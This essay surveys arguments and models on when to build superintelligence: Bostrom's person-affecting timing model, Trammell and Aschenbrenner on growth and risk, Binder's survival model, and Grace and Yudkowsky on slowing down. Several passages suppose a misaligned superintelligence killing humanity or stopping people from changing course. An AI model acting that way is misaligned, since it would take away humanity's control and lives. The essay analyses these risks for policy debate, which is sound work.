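The first part falls as speed increases and the second part rises. Setting the derivative, −a/v² + k, to zero gives the safest speed, v = √(a/k). If a is 0.2% and k is 0.1%, the safest speed is √2, or about 1.4 times today's speed.

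| Speed, relative to today | Risk from existing technology | Risk from experiments | Total risk per unit of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.40% | 0.05% | 0.45% |
| 1 | 0.20% | 0.10% | 0.30% |
| 1.4 | 0.14% | 0.14% | 0.28% |
| 2 | 0.10% | 0.20% | 0.30% |
| 4 | 0.05% | 0.40% | 0.45% |

In this example, quadrupling today's speed of progress is exactly as bad as halving it, and anything between today's speed and double makes little difference. If the experiments were eight times as dangerous (k = 0.8%), the safest speed would be half of today's.

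The safest speed of technological progress has become central to the latest versions of *Existential Risk and Growth*. In the December 2025 abstract, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) write that the risk-minimising rate of technology growth is typically above zero and "may easily be high". Below that rate, they argue, faster progress makes people both richer and safer. In earlier versions, they examined whether a given acceleration raises or lowers risk; they now look for the safest rate, which allows for the possibility that progress is too fast.

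Even if the safest speed is above zero, it may be slower than today's. The business publication 2PM overlooks this in *Strategy* (2026), which quotes the December 2025 paper at length and advises executives that slower progress is safer only under "extremely narrow conditions". In the example above, slower progress is safer whenever k is larger than a, meaning that this year's experiments are more dangerous than all existing technology. The people who most fear advanced AI believe something close to this about the years just before superintelligence.

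Safety policy could make speed less dangerous. When many risky experiments run at once, a planner has more reason to spend on safety, and some safety measures protect against all of them. Monitoring a city's wastewater for new diseases, for instance, costs the same whether one laboratory or ten are operating. Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that when policy responds this way, acceleration can lower total risk even if ζ is somewhat above 1. They caution that their formula exaggerates the effect, since each laboratory also needs its own protective equipment. The result also applies only once society has begun to give up consumption for safety, which in their simulation is about 25 years away.

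### What the models assume about policy

The planner in these models sees the danger, weighs it correctly and has the power to act for everyone. Real governments compete with one another, and each bears the full burden of its own restraint while sharing the benefit with the rest of the world. Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that slower progress reduces total risk only if policy fails badly enough, and for long enough, to outweigh the safety that greater wealth would buy. They do not claim that policy is perfect, and they cite work by Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley, who think that governments spend far too little on preventing catastrophes even by conventional cost-benefit standards.

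AI could also break the link between wealth and safety. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) points out that if people fix the values of a transformative AI before they realise that growth is increasing the danger, they may underestimate the risk and never act to reduce it. The Kuznets curve depends on people becoming richer, noticing the danger and then changing course, so their wealth would come too late to help if a powerful AI prevented them from changing course.

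### Why speeding up AI alone is different

In an earlier abstract of *Existential Risk and Growth*, Aschenbrenner and Trammell (2024) claimed that "acceleration" typically lowers the risk of catastrophe. By December 2024 they had made a change that matters a great deal for AI, narrowing the claim to "sector-neutral acceleration", which speeds up all technology in equal proportion.

The central derivation works because a faster society passes through exactly the same conditions as a slower one, only in less time. Suppose that at today's speed AI would reach some dangerous level in 20 years, and that by then researchers would also have 20 more years' worth of results in alignment, computer security and vaccine design. If everything moves twice as fast, AI reaches that level in 10 years and all of those results are ready. If only AI moves twice as fast, it still takes 10 years, but researchers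 have done just half of the protective work. Humanity then faces a combination of dangerous AI and weak protection that it would otherwise have avoided, and the derivation no longer applies.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a mathematical example in which faster progress is fatal because safety measures do not keep up. Technology A makes the world more dangerous, while safety measures improve over time at a pace that nobody can speed up, so the hazard is A/(1 + t)². If A grows like the square root of 1 + t, the cumulative hazard is 2 and humanity has about a 14% chance of survival. If A grows like (1 + t)<sup>1.5</sup>, the cumulative hazard is infinite and the chance of survival is zero.

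Some advocates of haste overlook the distinction. *AI acceleration*, from the newsletter Faster, please!, presents the 2024 results and concludes that "slowing AI progress may be the biggest risk of all". It argues that if making AI safely takes ten steps, taking them in 5 years means less exposure than taking them in 20. That is correct if the steps include the safety work and all of them can speed up together. But when companies spend more on computing power, they speed up only some of the steps. The extra spending does little to speed up others, such as writing laws or working out what a model is doing internally.

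Trammell and Aschenbrenner do not draw that conclusion. They note that people can often hasten or delay particular technologies, and that promoting vaccines while discouraging the tools for engineering pathogens may well reduce risk more than any change in overall speed. On AI, they mention the investor Marc Andreessen's hostile reaction to calls for heavy regulation, which one might read as a claim that society should never sacrifice much consumption for safety. If that claim is right, they write, "it is not for reasons presented in this paper", because in their model technological progress reduces risk largely by bringing strict regulation sooner.

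In their own simulation, the ten-year leap multiplies the chance of survival by about 1.011, so humanity would be worse off if the leap added a one-time risk of more than about 1.1%, for example because AI arrived before anyone knew how to align it. A higher hazard from existing technology would raise that threshold. But many people on both sides of the debate think the risk from AI is many times larger than 1%, so even a small proportional increase in it could exceed the threshold.

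An advocate of haste can reply that AI, unlike other technologies, could speed up all the rest, including the protective ones, so hastening it might come close to a sector-neutral acceleration. But this requires AI systems to advance safety work at least as much as they advance weapons and more powerful AI, and to do so before they become dangerous themselves. The models of growth and risk do not establish that this would happen.

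## The case for haste: the lives of people alive now

About 170,000 people die every day, or some 62 million a year. These deaths are central to Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, which argues that an aligned superintelligence could cure diseases and reverse ageing.

Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares called for a global ban on advanced AI in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), because they think a superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone. Bostrom answers that one could equally say that if nobody builds it, everyone dies.

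For the same reason, he rejects the common comparison with Russian roulette, in which anyone who refuses to play is safe. He instead compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a bypass operation. The patient could die during surgery, but without it the disease will kill him. Whether he should have the operation, and when, depends partly on how good his life would be afterwards and whether a more skilful surgeon will soon be available.

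The comparison with surgery leaves out an important difference, since a fatal operation kills only the patient, but a failed superintelligence could kill his children too.

### Launching now or never

Bostrom's simplest model compares launching a superintelligence immediately with never launching one. Without it, he assumes the average person has roughly 40 years left, which is global life expectancy (about 73) minus the median age (a little over 30). With it, he assumes everyone would have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. At that rate, people would live another 1,400 years on average.

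If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone at once, it raises average life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which means x below about 97%.

The threshold is lower if superintelligence achieves less. If it extended the average remaining life from 40 years to only 60, the threshold would be 33%, or 67% if life also became twice as good.

The 97% is the level of risk at which launching now gives people the same life expectancy as never launching, but those may not be the only options. If waiting ten years would halve the risk, launching now could be a serious mistake even at a risk far below 97%.

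### Choosing a date

Bostrom's next model lets a planner choose the launch date. Before the launch, people die at a constant rate m<sub>0</sub> = 1/40, or 2.5% a year. After a successful launch, the rate falls to m<sub>1</sub> = 1/1400. The risk that the launch kills everyone starts at p<sub>0</sub>, and safety work reduces it by a fraction g each year. For the calculus, he converts g into a continuous rate, r = −ln(1 − g), so the risk of a launch at time t is

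p(t) = p<sub>0</sub> × e<sup>−rt</sup>

The average person can then expect to live for

E(t) = (1 − e<sup>−m<sub>0</sub>t</sup>)/m<sub>0</sub> + e<sup>−m<sub>0</sub>t</sup> × (1 − p(t))/m<sub>1</sub>

more years. The first term counts the years people live before the launch. The second is the chance of being alive at the launch, times the chance that it succeeds, times 1,400 years. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best date:

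t* = (1/r) × ln[p<sub>0</sub>(m<sub>0</sub> + r)/(m<sub>0</sub> − m<sub>1</sub>)]

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best date is today.

The formula comes from comparing what people gain and lose by waiting a little longer. A person who dies in the meantime loses the chance of a successful launch, which costs m<sub>0</sub>(1 − p) per year. In return, the risk falls by rp per year, and people also live through the waiting time itself, which adds the small amount m<sub>1</sub>. The two sides balance when the risk is

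p* = (m<sub>0</sub> − m<sub>1</sub>)/(m<sub>0</sub> + r)

The planner should wait while the risk is above p* and launch once it has fallen that far.

Suppose safety work cuts the risk by 5% of its current level each year. Then r is about 0.051 and p* is about 32%. If the risk starts at 20%, it is already below the threshold, so it is best to launch at once. If it starts at 50%, it is best to wait 8.8 years, until the risk falls to 32%.

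The next table shows what other launch dates would mean in the second case.

| Wait | Risk at launch | Share of today's people still alive | Average remaining life expectancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 100% | 700 years |
| 8.8 years | 32% | 80% | 774 years |
| 20 years | 18% | 61% | 713 years |
| 50 years | 4% | 29% | 414 years |

Waiting 50 years makes the launch much safer, but most people now alive would not live to benefit. The best date is only slightly better than the dates around it. Waiting 20 years gives people a slightly longer life expectancy than launching today, with a far lower risk of extinction.

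If people could expect a million years of life after a successful launch, rather than 1,400, the 8.8-year wait would shorten by only about seven months, because 1,400 years is already so much longer than 40. Several readers thought the 1,400-year figure was arbitrary, and one expected a million years to favour immediate launch in almost every case. Lowering the figure to 60 years has a much larger effect, making the best wait about 30 years.

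### Why fast and slow safety progress both favour an early launch

The best wait depends on how quickly safety work reduces the risk. The table below gives Bostrom's results, except for the 5%-a-year row, which is calculated from his formula.

| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% | Starting risk 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | At once | At once | At once | At once |
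| 1% | At once | At once | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 5% | At once | 8.8 years | 18.0 years | 21.3 years |
| 10% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

(For a starting risk of 95% falling by 1% a year, Bostrom's table prints 14.3 years, but his formula gives 31.4.)

The longest waits make sense when the risk falls at a moderate rate, because each year of work still makes a useful difference but the work takes a long time. If the risk hardly falls, people die during the wait for almost no gain in safety. If it falls very fast, a year or two of work removes most of it, and there is little reason to wait longer. Bostrom also considers the case where progress speeds up once AGI exists, which favours a short pause at that point.

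The top row assumes that safety work cannot reduce the risk. In that case, a planner who faces a 95% chance of extinction should launch immediately, because a 5% chance of 1,400 years gives an expected 70 years, compared with 40 without launching. But if safety work cuts the risk by even 1% a year, the best wait at the same starting risk is three decades.

### How many people a delay would cost

The model overstates how many people would die during a short delay. At its death rate of 2.5% a year, about 200 million of the world's roughly eight billion people would die each year, more than three times the actual 62 million. Many people alive today are young and will probably live for several more decades, but the model applies the same constant death rate to everyone from the start.

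The actual death rate is a little under 0.8% a year. Using that figure instead of 2.5% lowers the threshold in the example above from 32% to about 12%. If the risk starts at 20%, the planner should then wait several years instead of launching at once. The death rate among people now alive will rise as they age, so the threshold will rise too, but for the first few decades fewer people would die during a delay than the model implies.

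Medical progress would further reduce what people lose by waiting. If ordinary medicine raised average remaining life to 200 years, the best wait would increase from about 9 years to about 37, assuming a starting risk of 50% that falls by 5% a year. Bostrom says that if people became confident of cutting age-related decline by 90% within five years, it might make sense to postpone AGI for 50 years, since most people could still expect to be alive then. One reader complained that the paper never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is. Bostrom replied, without giving numbers, that longevity research has been slow so far, though AI short of superintelligence might speed it up.

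### What the extra years are worth

So far, a year of life in the distant future has counted as much as one today. Bostrom varies this assumption in several ways. Each row of the following table keeps the assumptions of the rows above it and adds one more.

| What the planner counts | Risk 50%, falling 10% a year | Risk 50%, falling 1% a year | Risk 80%, falling 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life | 9.4 years | At once | 14.3 years |
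| Discounted at 3% a year | 11.3 years | 29.1 years | 75.8 years |
| Life twice as good after launch | 6.7 years | At once | 27.1 years |
| Aversion to risk | 8.4 years | 4.4 years | 31.7 years |

Discounting means valuing a year of life less the further off it is. At 3% a year, 1,400 more years of life are worth about 33 undiscounted years, and 40 more years are worth about 18. The longer life is then worth less than twice as much as the shorter one, and the highest risk at which launching now beats never launching drops from 97% to 44%. Bostrom concludes that discounting rarely leads to very long delays unless the rate is quite high. But when safety progress is slow, his own 3% rate adds decades to the wait.

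A better quality of life after the launch favours an earlier date. It can also reverse the effect of discounting, because impatient people want the better life to begin soon. If life becomes twice as good and a 50% risk falls by 10% a year, the best wait is 7.7 years at a discount rate of 1.5% and 5.7 years at 5%. At a 3% discount rate, with the risk still falling by 10% a year, immediate launch is wrong if the risk is above about 34%. This holds even if the new life would be infinitely good, because a short wait makes people more likely to get it.

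Aversion to risk usually lengthens the wait. Few people would accept a coin toss that doubles their remaining life if it lands heads and kills them if it lands tails. Bostrom represents this caution with a formula in which each extra year adds less value than the one before, and he bases the rate of decline on research in health economics. The resulting caution is fairly mild. Leaving discounting aside, a person with 40 years left who followed the formula would accept an even chance of dying immediately or living about 102 more years. Many people would surely refuse, and anyone more cautious than the formula would want to wait longer.

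### When the benefit is wealth

Charles Jones considered a similar choice in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024). As Bostrom summarises it, a planner decides how long to run an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. The best length of time depends heavily on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose the AI raises consumption by 8% a year and has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. Switching it off ends both the growth and the danger. Another year of AI is worthwhile as long as a permanent 8% increase in consumption is worth a 1% chance of everyone dying. The planner should therefore switch the AI off when people value a year of life at eight times what they consume in a year.

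Suppose they value it at five times their consumption today. With the same AI, how long the planner runs it then depends on γ, which determines the value of being rich. If γ is 1, the planner runs the AI for about 38 years, and people become 20 times richer at a total extinction risk of 31%. If γ is 2, the planner stops after about five years, when people are 50% richer and the total risk has reached 5%.

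Jones also found that the planner should tolerate much more risk if the AI reduces mortality, since even rich people want to live longer. The case for accepting a high risk of extinction therefore depends mainly on whether superintelligence would extend life, and much less on whether it would make people wealthy.

### The old, the sick and the poor

An average over everyone alive hides large differences between people. In the example with a 50% risk that falls by 5% a year, someone who expects to live another 10 years does best with an immediate launch, while someone with 60 years left does best with a launch in about 15 years. People whose lives are hard also have less to lose from a failed launch and more to gain from a successful one.

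Many moral theories give extra weight to benefits for people who are badly off. Bostrom argues that this favours an earlier launch, since the old, the sick and the poor have the most reason to hurry. According to Bostrom, people in poor countries have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries, even though poor countries have younger populations.

The argument would weaken if a person who reaches about 70 has already had a full life and gains little from more years. The young would then have the most to lose from a failed launch, and the best launch date would be considerably later. Bostrom rejects this view because he thinks it confuses age with the illness and loneliness that now often come with it. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. These patients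 valued their time highly even in poor health, but they were not choosing whether to risk the lives of everyone younger.

### Is a 97% risk acceptable?

The now-or-never threshold drew some of the strongest criticism in the paper's forum discussion. One reader cited a footnote where Bostrom says the risk could also stand for the expected fraction of humanity that dies. By that measure, a 97% chance that everyone dies is equivalent to killing 97% of people for certain so that the rest can live 1,400 years. The reader thought almost everyone would find the certain killing horrible. The gamble is arguably worse, because it would probably leave nobody to carry on.

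Bostrom replied that the simple model shows only that launching would raise life expectancy under the stated assumptions, not that such a risk is acceptable. The model does not account for risk aversion or how the benefits are distributed. He added that killing people selected by lottery may be morally different from allowing a technology to proceed, even if the numbers match.

This is a fair answer about the 97%, although the paper's abstract says that high probabilities of catastrophe are "often worth accepting". As the reader pointed out, it doesn't settle the objection, because the planner in the later models also accepts large risks. In the example where the risk starts at 50%, the planner launches while there is still a 32% chance that everyone will die.

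The models also assume that death is the worst outcome and that everyone benefits if superintelligence succeeds. Some readers feared that a few powerful people would control the superintelligence and keep everyone else in permanent servitude. Others doubted that the whole world would receive the life-extending treatments. If only half of humanity did, the average benefit would be much smaller. But Bostrom also notes that a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone, so the risk of extinction may be lower than the risk of misalignment.

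### Children, and a world that continues

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Haggstrom objects that the models count people's well-being but leave out most of what they want. Many people want their children to outlive them and humanity to continue after they die. He thinks most people would find it absurd to accept even a 1% chance of extinction for a life of 1,000 years.

Bostrom thinks people's concerns for their relatives roughly cancel out. A grandmother might prefer a later AI launch for the sake of her grandchildren, who have more time to wait, but the grandchildren might want an earlier one for her sake.

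They may cancel if the only issue is who lives long enough to benefit, but not if people care about what happens after they die. A woman who dies of old age can take comfort in knowing that her family lives on, but if a failed launch kills her, it kills them too. In the model, her death counts the same in both cases.

Even a modest concern for future generations changes the best launch date considerably. One reader adapted the model by supposing that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for those generations. In the example with a 50% starting risk, that would reduce average life expectancy from 774 years to about 696. It would also delay the launch from about 9 years from now to about 22, and the risk of extinction would fall from 32% to 16%. The date can move this far because life expectancy changes little with the launch date near its peak.

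The EA Forum essay *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* defends giving priority to the near term. It argues that people rightly refuse to accept devastating losses over the coming decades for benefits calculated over the next billion years, because nobody can predict consequences so far ahead. This is a good reason to distrust calculations about trillions of future people, but it does not answer someone who wants delay so that her grandchildren survive the next 30 years. Bostrom's case for haste also depends on predicting the distant future, because most of its benefit is years that people would live centuries from now.

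### One moral standard, and no policy

In the forum discussion, one critic compared the person-affecting view to the outlook of a sociopath who will kill anyone to stay alive, and said that choosing it settled the answer in advance. Bostrom replied that the paper's title makes clear its focus on existing people, and that governments usually consider an even narrower group, since they care little about foreigners. His earlier papers took an impersonal view that is even further from how governments decide. He sees value in working out what each moral view implies, because the right one may combine several.

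The critic answered that governments do plan for later generations, for instance when they store nuclear waste. Bostrom agreed that governments do not follow any single moral view consistently, but noted that they spend far more on people alive today. Both can be right, because governments may care much less about future people than about present ones and still be unwilling to risk human extinction to benefit the present generation.

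Bostrom also writes that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, because nobody can simply set the date, and attempts to change it have other effects. Haggstrom calls the restriction to existing people "a kind of deniability clause". He holds Bostrom responsible for publishing this analysis first and leaving the impersonal one for later, and he worries about how policymakers will use it. His worry about the paper's influence is reasonable, but it does not show any error in the calculations.

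Haggstrom also complains that the paper never mentions consent. A heart patient decides for himself whether to have the operation, and a surgeon may not operate on him merely because the odds are good. Haggstrom accepts that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a complete ban, but he thinks nobody should build a superintelligence without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. A defender of haste could reply that a ban would also impose a decision on people who never agreed to it, including dying patients who would gladly take the risk. But those patients would also be choosing for everyone else, including people with decades left to live.

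## The case for delay: time for safety work

A delay of fifty years would deprive most people now alive of their chance to benefit from superintelligence. If everyone who might ever live also counts, the lost time hardly matters. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) reaches this conclusion through an argument that at first seems to favor speed overwhelmingly.

The Virgo Supercluster, a group of galaxies that includes our own, contains roughly 10<sup>13</sup> stars. If about ten billion people could live around each star, every second we delay settling the supercluster would lose the potential for more than ten trillion lives. If minds could run on computers, the loss would be about 10<sup>29</sup> lives a second. For a utilitarian, who wants to maximise total well-being, the most urgent task would therefore seem to be speeding up technological progress.

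But galaxies last for billions of years, while people could realistically hasten or delay technology only by years or decades. Such a delay would lose only a tiny fraction of the future that extinction would eliminate. Bostrom concludes that reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth "a delay of over 10 million years".

He does not show the sum, but it is easy to reconstruct. Suppose that a civilization that survives goes on producing value at a steady rate for L years. A delay of D years loses a fraction D/L of that value, and one percentage point of risk loses 1% of it on average. The two losses are equal when

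D = 0.01 × L

If L is one billion years, D is 10 million years, and if L is several billion, D is larger. By the same reasoning, a one-year delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than one part in a billion.

The result depends on giving distant lives nearly full weight. Bostrom says his argument holds under some discounting of the future, but not much. At a discount rate of 1% a year, reducing the risk by one percentage point justifies about one year of delay.

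The ten-million-year figure also holds only if nothing else goes wrong in the meantime. If other hazards add a risk of 0.2% a year, a five-year delay cancels the whole percentage point gained. On the impersonal view, then, whether a delay is good depends on whether it lowers the total risk, and the lost time can be ignored. Bostrom could publish *Astronomical Waste* and recommend building superintelligence "as soon as possible" in the same year because he thought an early superintelligence would lower the total risk.

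### The best wait when only survival counts

A minimal model by Binder (2021), which Bostrom describes in his survey of earlier work, weighs the danger of waiting against the danger of launching. Let m be the yearly hazard from everything except superintelligence, p<sub>0</sub> the risk that a launch today would destroy humanity, and r the rate at which safety work reduces that risk. If humanity waits T years, its chance of survival is

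S(T) = e<sup>−mT</sup> × (1 − p<sub>0</sub> × e<sup>−rT</sup>)

Here e<sup>−mT</sup> is the chance of surviving the wait, and the bracket is the chance that the launch then succeeds. A successful launch ends all further danger.

Write p for the launch risk at a given moment. Waiting slightly longer exposes humanity to the hazard m, which matters only if the launch would have succeeded, so it costs m(1 − p) per year. In return the launch risk falls by rp per year. These balance when

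p* = m/(m + r)

Humanity should wait while the risk is above p* and launch when it gets there, which takes (1/r) × ln(p<sub>0</sub>/p*) years.

With a hazard of 0.2% a year and a launch risk that falls by 5% of its current level each year, p* is about 3.8%. The best wait is then about 33 years if the risk starts at 20%, and about 50 years if it starts at 50%. In Bostrom's person-affecting model, with the same rate of safety progress, it is best to launch at once if the risk starts at 20% and to wait about nine years if it starts at 50%. The waits are shorter mainly because Bostrom's model uses a 2.5% yearly chance of death, while Binder's uses a 0.2% yearly chance of extinction.

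The next table follows the example with a 50% starting risk.

| Wait | Chance of surviving the wait | Risk at launch | Overall chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| 10 years | 98% | 30% | 69% |
| 20 years | 96% | 18% | 79% |
| 50 years | 90% | 4% | 87% |
| 100 years | 82% | 0.3% | 82% |
| 200 years | 67% | Almost none | 67% |

Launching forty years too early lowers the chance of survival by 18 percentage points, while launching fifty years too late lowers it by about 5. With these numbers, a planner who is unsure of the right date should err on the late side.

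The best wait is much shorter in a more dangerous world. At a hazard of 1% a year, the best waits drop from 33 and 50 years to 4 and 22, while at 0.02% a year they rise to about 77 and 95. The rate of safety progress matters as much. If safety work cuts the risk by only 1% a year, the best wait from a 50% risk is about 110 years, after which humanity should launch even though the risk is still 17%.

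If safety work achieves nothing, p* is 100% and an immediate launch is best under the model, however dangerous the launch is, because the model includes no way for the hazard to fall without superintelligence. If people could reduce the hazard by other means, such as better institutions, they would have a reason to wait even if alignment research made no progress.

In the model, safety work could also backfire. By the same formula, a government that sees a 1% yearly chance of its own destruction would launch once the risk from launching fell to 16%. An advance that cut that risk from 20% to 10% could therefore prompt it to launch at once, about two decades earlier than would be best for humanity as a whole.

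### Why Yudkowsky changed his mind

In 1999 Yudkowsky wanted AI as fast as possible, almost regardless of how likely it was to be hostile, but by the end of 2002 he had changed his mind. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky (2008) recalls realising that even if you did everything you were supposed to do, "Nature was still allowed to kill you", and that even a sound argument that a plan was the best available gave no protection. He saw that he had avoided revising his plans for six years, and that he had to stop and admit he was not ready.

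His case for haste had been that sort of argument. It compared AI with nanotechnology and concluded that AI was the less dangerous of the two, but that did not mean anyone would survive it. This insight alone would not defeat the case, because even if every option is deadly, the least deadly is still the one to choose. He had also changed his view of what people could do about the danger. He had once thought that a superintelligence would turn out benevolent or hostile whatever its makers did, but he now thought that it would be fatal unless they had solved alignment first.

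In the discussion below the post, Yudkowsky argues that alignment cannot wait until the rest of the system is built. "Do the right thing", he writes, "is not a module, it is the AI". On this view, alignment rules out a large share of possible designs, so a team that first builds whatever works may end up with a system that nobody can make safe. He says he had already solved a handful of basic problems that looked to him like "automatic killers", and that other people wanted to go ahead without understanding even those.

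Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, disagreed. He expected that solving alignment would take longer than building the first powerful AI, so a group that insisted on solving alignment first would probably lose the race, and its work would be unlikely to affect humanity's future. He also thought that anyone who worked on alignment without a concrete design would miss important things. Another reader, Vladimir Nesov, replied that there is no point in finishing sooner unless you know that your plan leads to a good outcome. Yudkowsky advised researchers to ignore their rivals and the time pressure, because otherwise they would never see what solving the problem required.

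This is sensible advice to a researcher, but it does nothing about the rivals. If a careless group is going to finish first, waiting by a careful group helps only if its results reach the careless group or someone slows that group down.

*Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) describes conditions in which sharing results would be enough to make patience worthwhile. In one of its models, two developers choose how to divide their effort between speed and safety, and one puts everything into speed. An unaligned AGI has a 7% chance of causing doom and a further 7% chance of locking the world into some mediocre state. Half of whatever safety work one developer does also protects the other's system. With these settings, and a few more that make it worse for the racing developer to win, the other should still put everything into safety, even though it has no chance of finishing first.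 Its work brings the racing developer halfway to full safety, which is worth more than a chance of winning. Grace admits that her models are flawed and that their results are sensitive to the settings. A racing developer might also ignore the safety work, in which case the only remedy left is to slow it down.

### Work that more people cannot hurry

The argument for delay needs more than the claim that safety work takes time, because AI also takes time. If everything slowed down equally, AI would arrive later and safety researchers would be no further along when it did. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?*, gave a reason to expect otherwise. (FAI stands for "friendly AI", his term for an aligned superintelligence.)

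Some work is parallel, so more people can speed it up by doing different parts at the same time, while in serial work each step depends on the one before. Yudkowsky thought that building powerful AI was mostly parallel, since people could build it from many pieces and make up for missing insight with computing power. Alignment seemed to him more mathematical and more dependent on insight. He thought the most likely cause of failure was the length of the chain of reasoning needed for a theory of how an AI could improve itself and remain stable.

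Suppose, for example, that powerful AI takes 1,000 researcher-years of work, which any number of people can share, and that alignment takes 15 one-year steps, which must be done in order and can't be shortened. With 50 AI researchers, powerful AI arrives after 20 years, five years after the alignment work is finished. If a richer society pays for twice as many researchers in both fields, powerful AI arrives after 10 years, with a third of the alignment work still to do.

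Yudkowsky suspected that slower economic growth was good news, and he would have preferred a world where unaligned AI was due in 2055 to one where it was due in 2035. To the objection that growth also provides more money and more geniuses for safety work, he answered that it provides more of both for AI research in general, which makes better use of them than safety work does. This counts against the claim that speeding up all technology in equal proportion lowers risk, because doubling every field's budget would not speed them all up equally.

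*Economic growth and parallelization of work*, a reply posted twelve days later, reversed the argument, claiming that growth is more like slowing time down than speeding it up. It points out that if the population stays the same, growth means that each person gets more done in a lifetime. A researcher whose car drives itself, for example, has more hours to think. One person can then do in sequence what several people would otherwise have done, each starting out ignorant, and long chains of reasoning benefit most from this.

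The reply is right about any growth that saves researchers time. But driving and housework take up a limited number of hours. A society that grows ten times richer can buy ten times as many computers, but its researchers don't get ten times as many hours to think. Growth would favour alignment only if it sped up thinking roughly as much as it sped up the other inputs to AI, and the reply leaves open whether it does.

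One reader objected that economic growth is a poor proxy for the speed of research, since a cold war between the United States and China would slow growth but pour money into military technology, including AI. Yudkowsky agreed. Another commenter added that high growth with total peace would be much better than the reverse, partly because companies seem more likely than a nation at war to settle for limited AI tools. Yudkowsky was asking whether a good person should pass up chances to help the economy grow. He never proposed sabotaging it, which he expected to be risky and have very little effect.

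The serial argument is stronger when applied to slowing AI itself, which would give alignment more time without making everybody poorer. But it assumes that most alignment work has to be done in sequence. If much of the work consists of experiments on existing systems, more people and computers will speed that up too, and the advantage of going slowly shrinks.

### From slowing down to a ban

For years the people most worried about AI hardly considered slowing it down. Grace mocks them for spending 15 years trying to design a perfectly good superintelligence, finding it too hard, and then dismissing the idea of stopping the dangerous kind because it would mean coordinating a lot of people. She thinks they applied a double standard, because they worked hard to overcome enormous obstacles in alignment but treated obstacles to restraint as a reason not to try.

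She has no strong view on whether anyone should try to slow AI research, but thinks the first guess should be a strong "probably". She uses "slowing down" to mean any of the following: making less AI progress in general, shifting people and money from risky projects to safer ones, or halting particular kinds of work until people can be highly confident that they are safe.

One can support delay without being very pessimistic about AI. Grace reports that the median machine-learning researcher in surveys put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 5–10%. In Binder's model, with the hazard and the rate of safety progress used above, a starting risk of 5% justifies waiting about 6 years, and a starting risk of 10% justifies waiting about 19.

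Yudkowsky and Soares want far more and call for a global ban. In Bostrom's summary, the ban would extend to the computing infrastructure behind advanced AI and to research into better algorithms, and the treaty would have no end date. Even so, Bostrom reads them as wanting humanity to build superintelligence eventually, with the help of genetically enhanced researchers and presumably after a very long delay.

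An open-ended treaty makes sense for people who put the initial risk at 95%. In Binder's model, their best wait is about 63 years if the risk falls by 5% a year and about 174 years if it falls by 1%. Nobody knows which rate is closer to the truth, so any date set in the treaty could be off by a century.

### The danger that a delay never ends

A treaty without an end date may never end. Bostrom warns that a pause presented as a brief moratorium could become "a de facto permaban", or that governments could keep extending it without declaring it permanent. Grace has heard a ruder version of this objection, which is whether the plan is to never build powerful AI and to die when the sun swallows the Earth.

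On the impersonal view this charge is serious, because a permanent ban might count as an existential catastrophe even if nobody died from it.

Grace's third kind of slowing down offers part of an answer, because it halts work only until people can be confident that it is safe. The halt would be permanent only if the systems were inherently dangerous. Later generations could also repeal a ban that had lasted too long, but nobody could undo an extinction. One of Grace's examples of restraint shows that bans do get lifted, though it can take decades. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterial infection, from the 1970s until the 2000s, although the disease was killing half a million people a year worldwide.

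The weight this objection deserves depends on how dangerous AI is to begin with. The table below again uses a hazard of 0.2% a year and a launch risk that falls by 5% a year. It treats a permanent ban as no better than extinction, which is the assumption least favourable to delay. The last column gives the chance of a permanent ban at which a planned pause does no better than an immediate launch.

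| Risk of launching today | Best wait | Survival with an immediate launch | Survival if the pause ends on time | Chance of a permanent ban that cancels the benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6 years | 95% | 95.2% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 19 years | 90% | 93% | 3% |
| 20% | 33 years | 80% | 90% | 11% |
| 50% | 50 years | 50% | 87% | 43% |

Someone who puts the risk at 5% has good reason to oppose a pause that has even a slight chance of becoming permanent, while someone who puts it at 50% should accept a pause even if that chance is nearly 50%. The two could therefore disagree about the treaty even if they agreed completely about how governments behave.

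None of this helps people who are already old. Grace understands why people worry that a delay which is fine for future generations could mean dying "on the cusp of a utopian eternity". She counts this worry among the less altruistic motives for opposing delay, but on the person-affecting view it is the main argument.

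## A third position: go fast first, pause late, and change the order

People can speed up one technology while slowing another, and they can move quickly through one stage of AI development and slowly through the next. Some writers therefore reject the choice between haste and delay, since the cases for both rest on the assumption that progress has a single speed.

### Changing the order of arrival

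In his 2002 paper on existential risks, and again in *Superintelligence*, Bostrom proposed differential technological development, which means hastening protective technologies and slowing dangerous ones. The policy suits people who doubt that humanity can refuse an invention forever, because they may still be able to influence which technologies arrive first.

Suppose, with invented dates, that a tool for designing pathogens is due in 10 years and a good defence in 15. Humanity would then be exposed for five years. Doubling the speed of all technology would cut the exposure to two and a half years. Delaying the tool by three years and bringing the defence forward by two would remove it.

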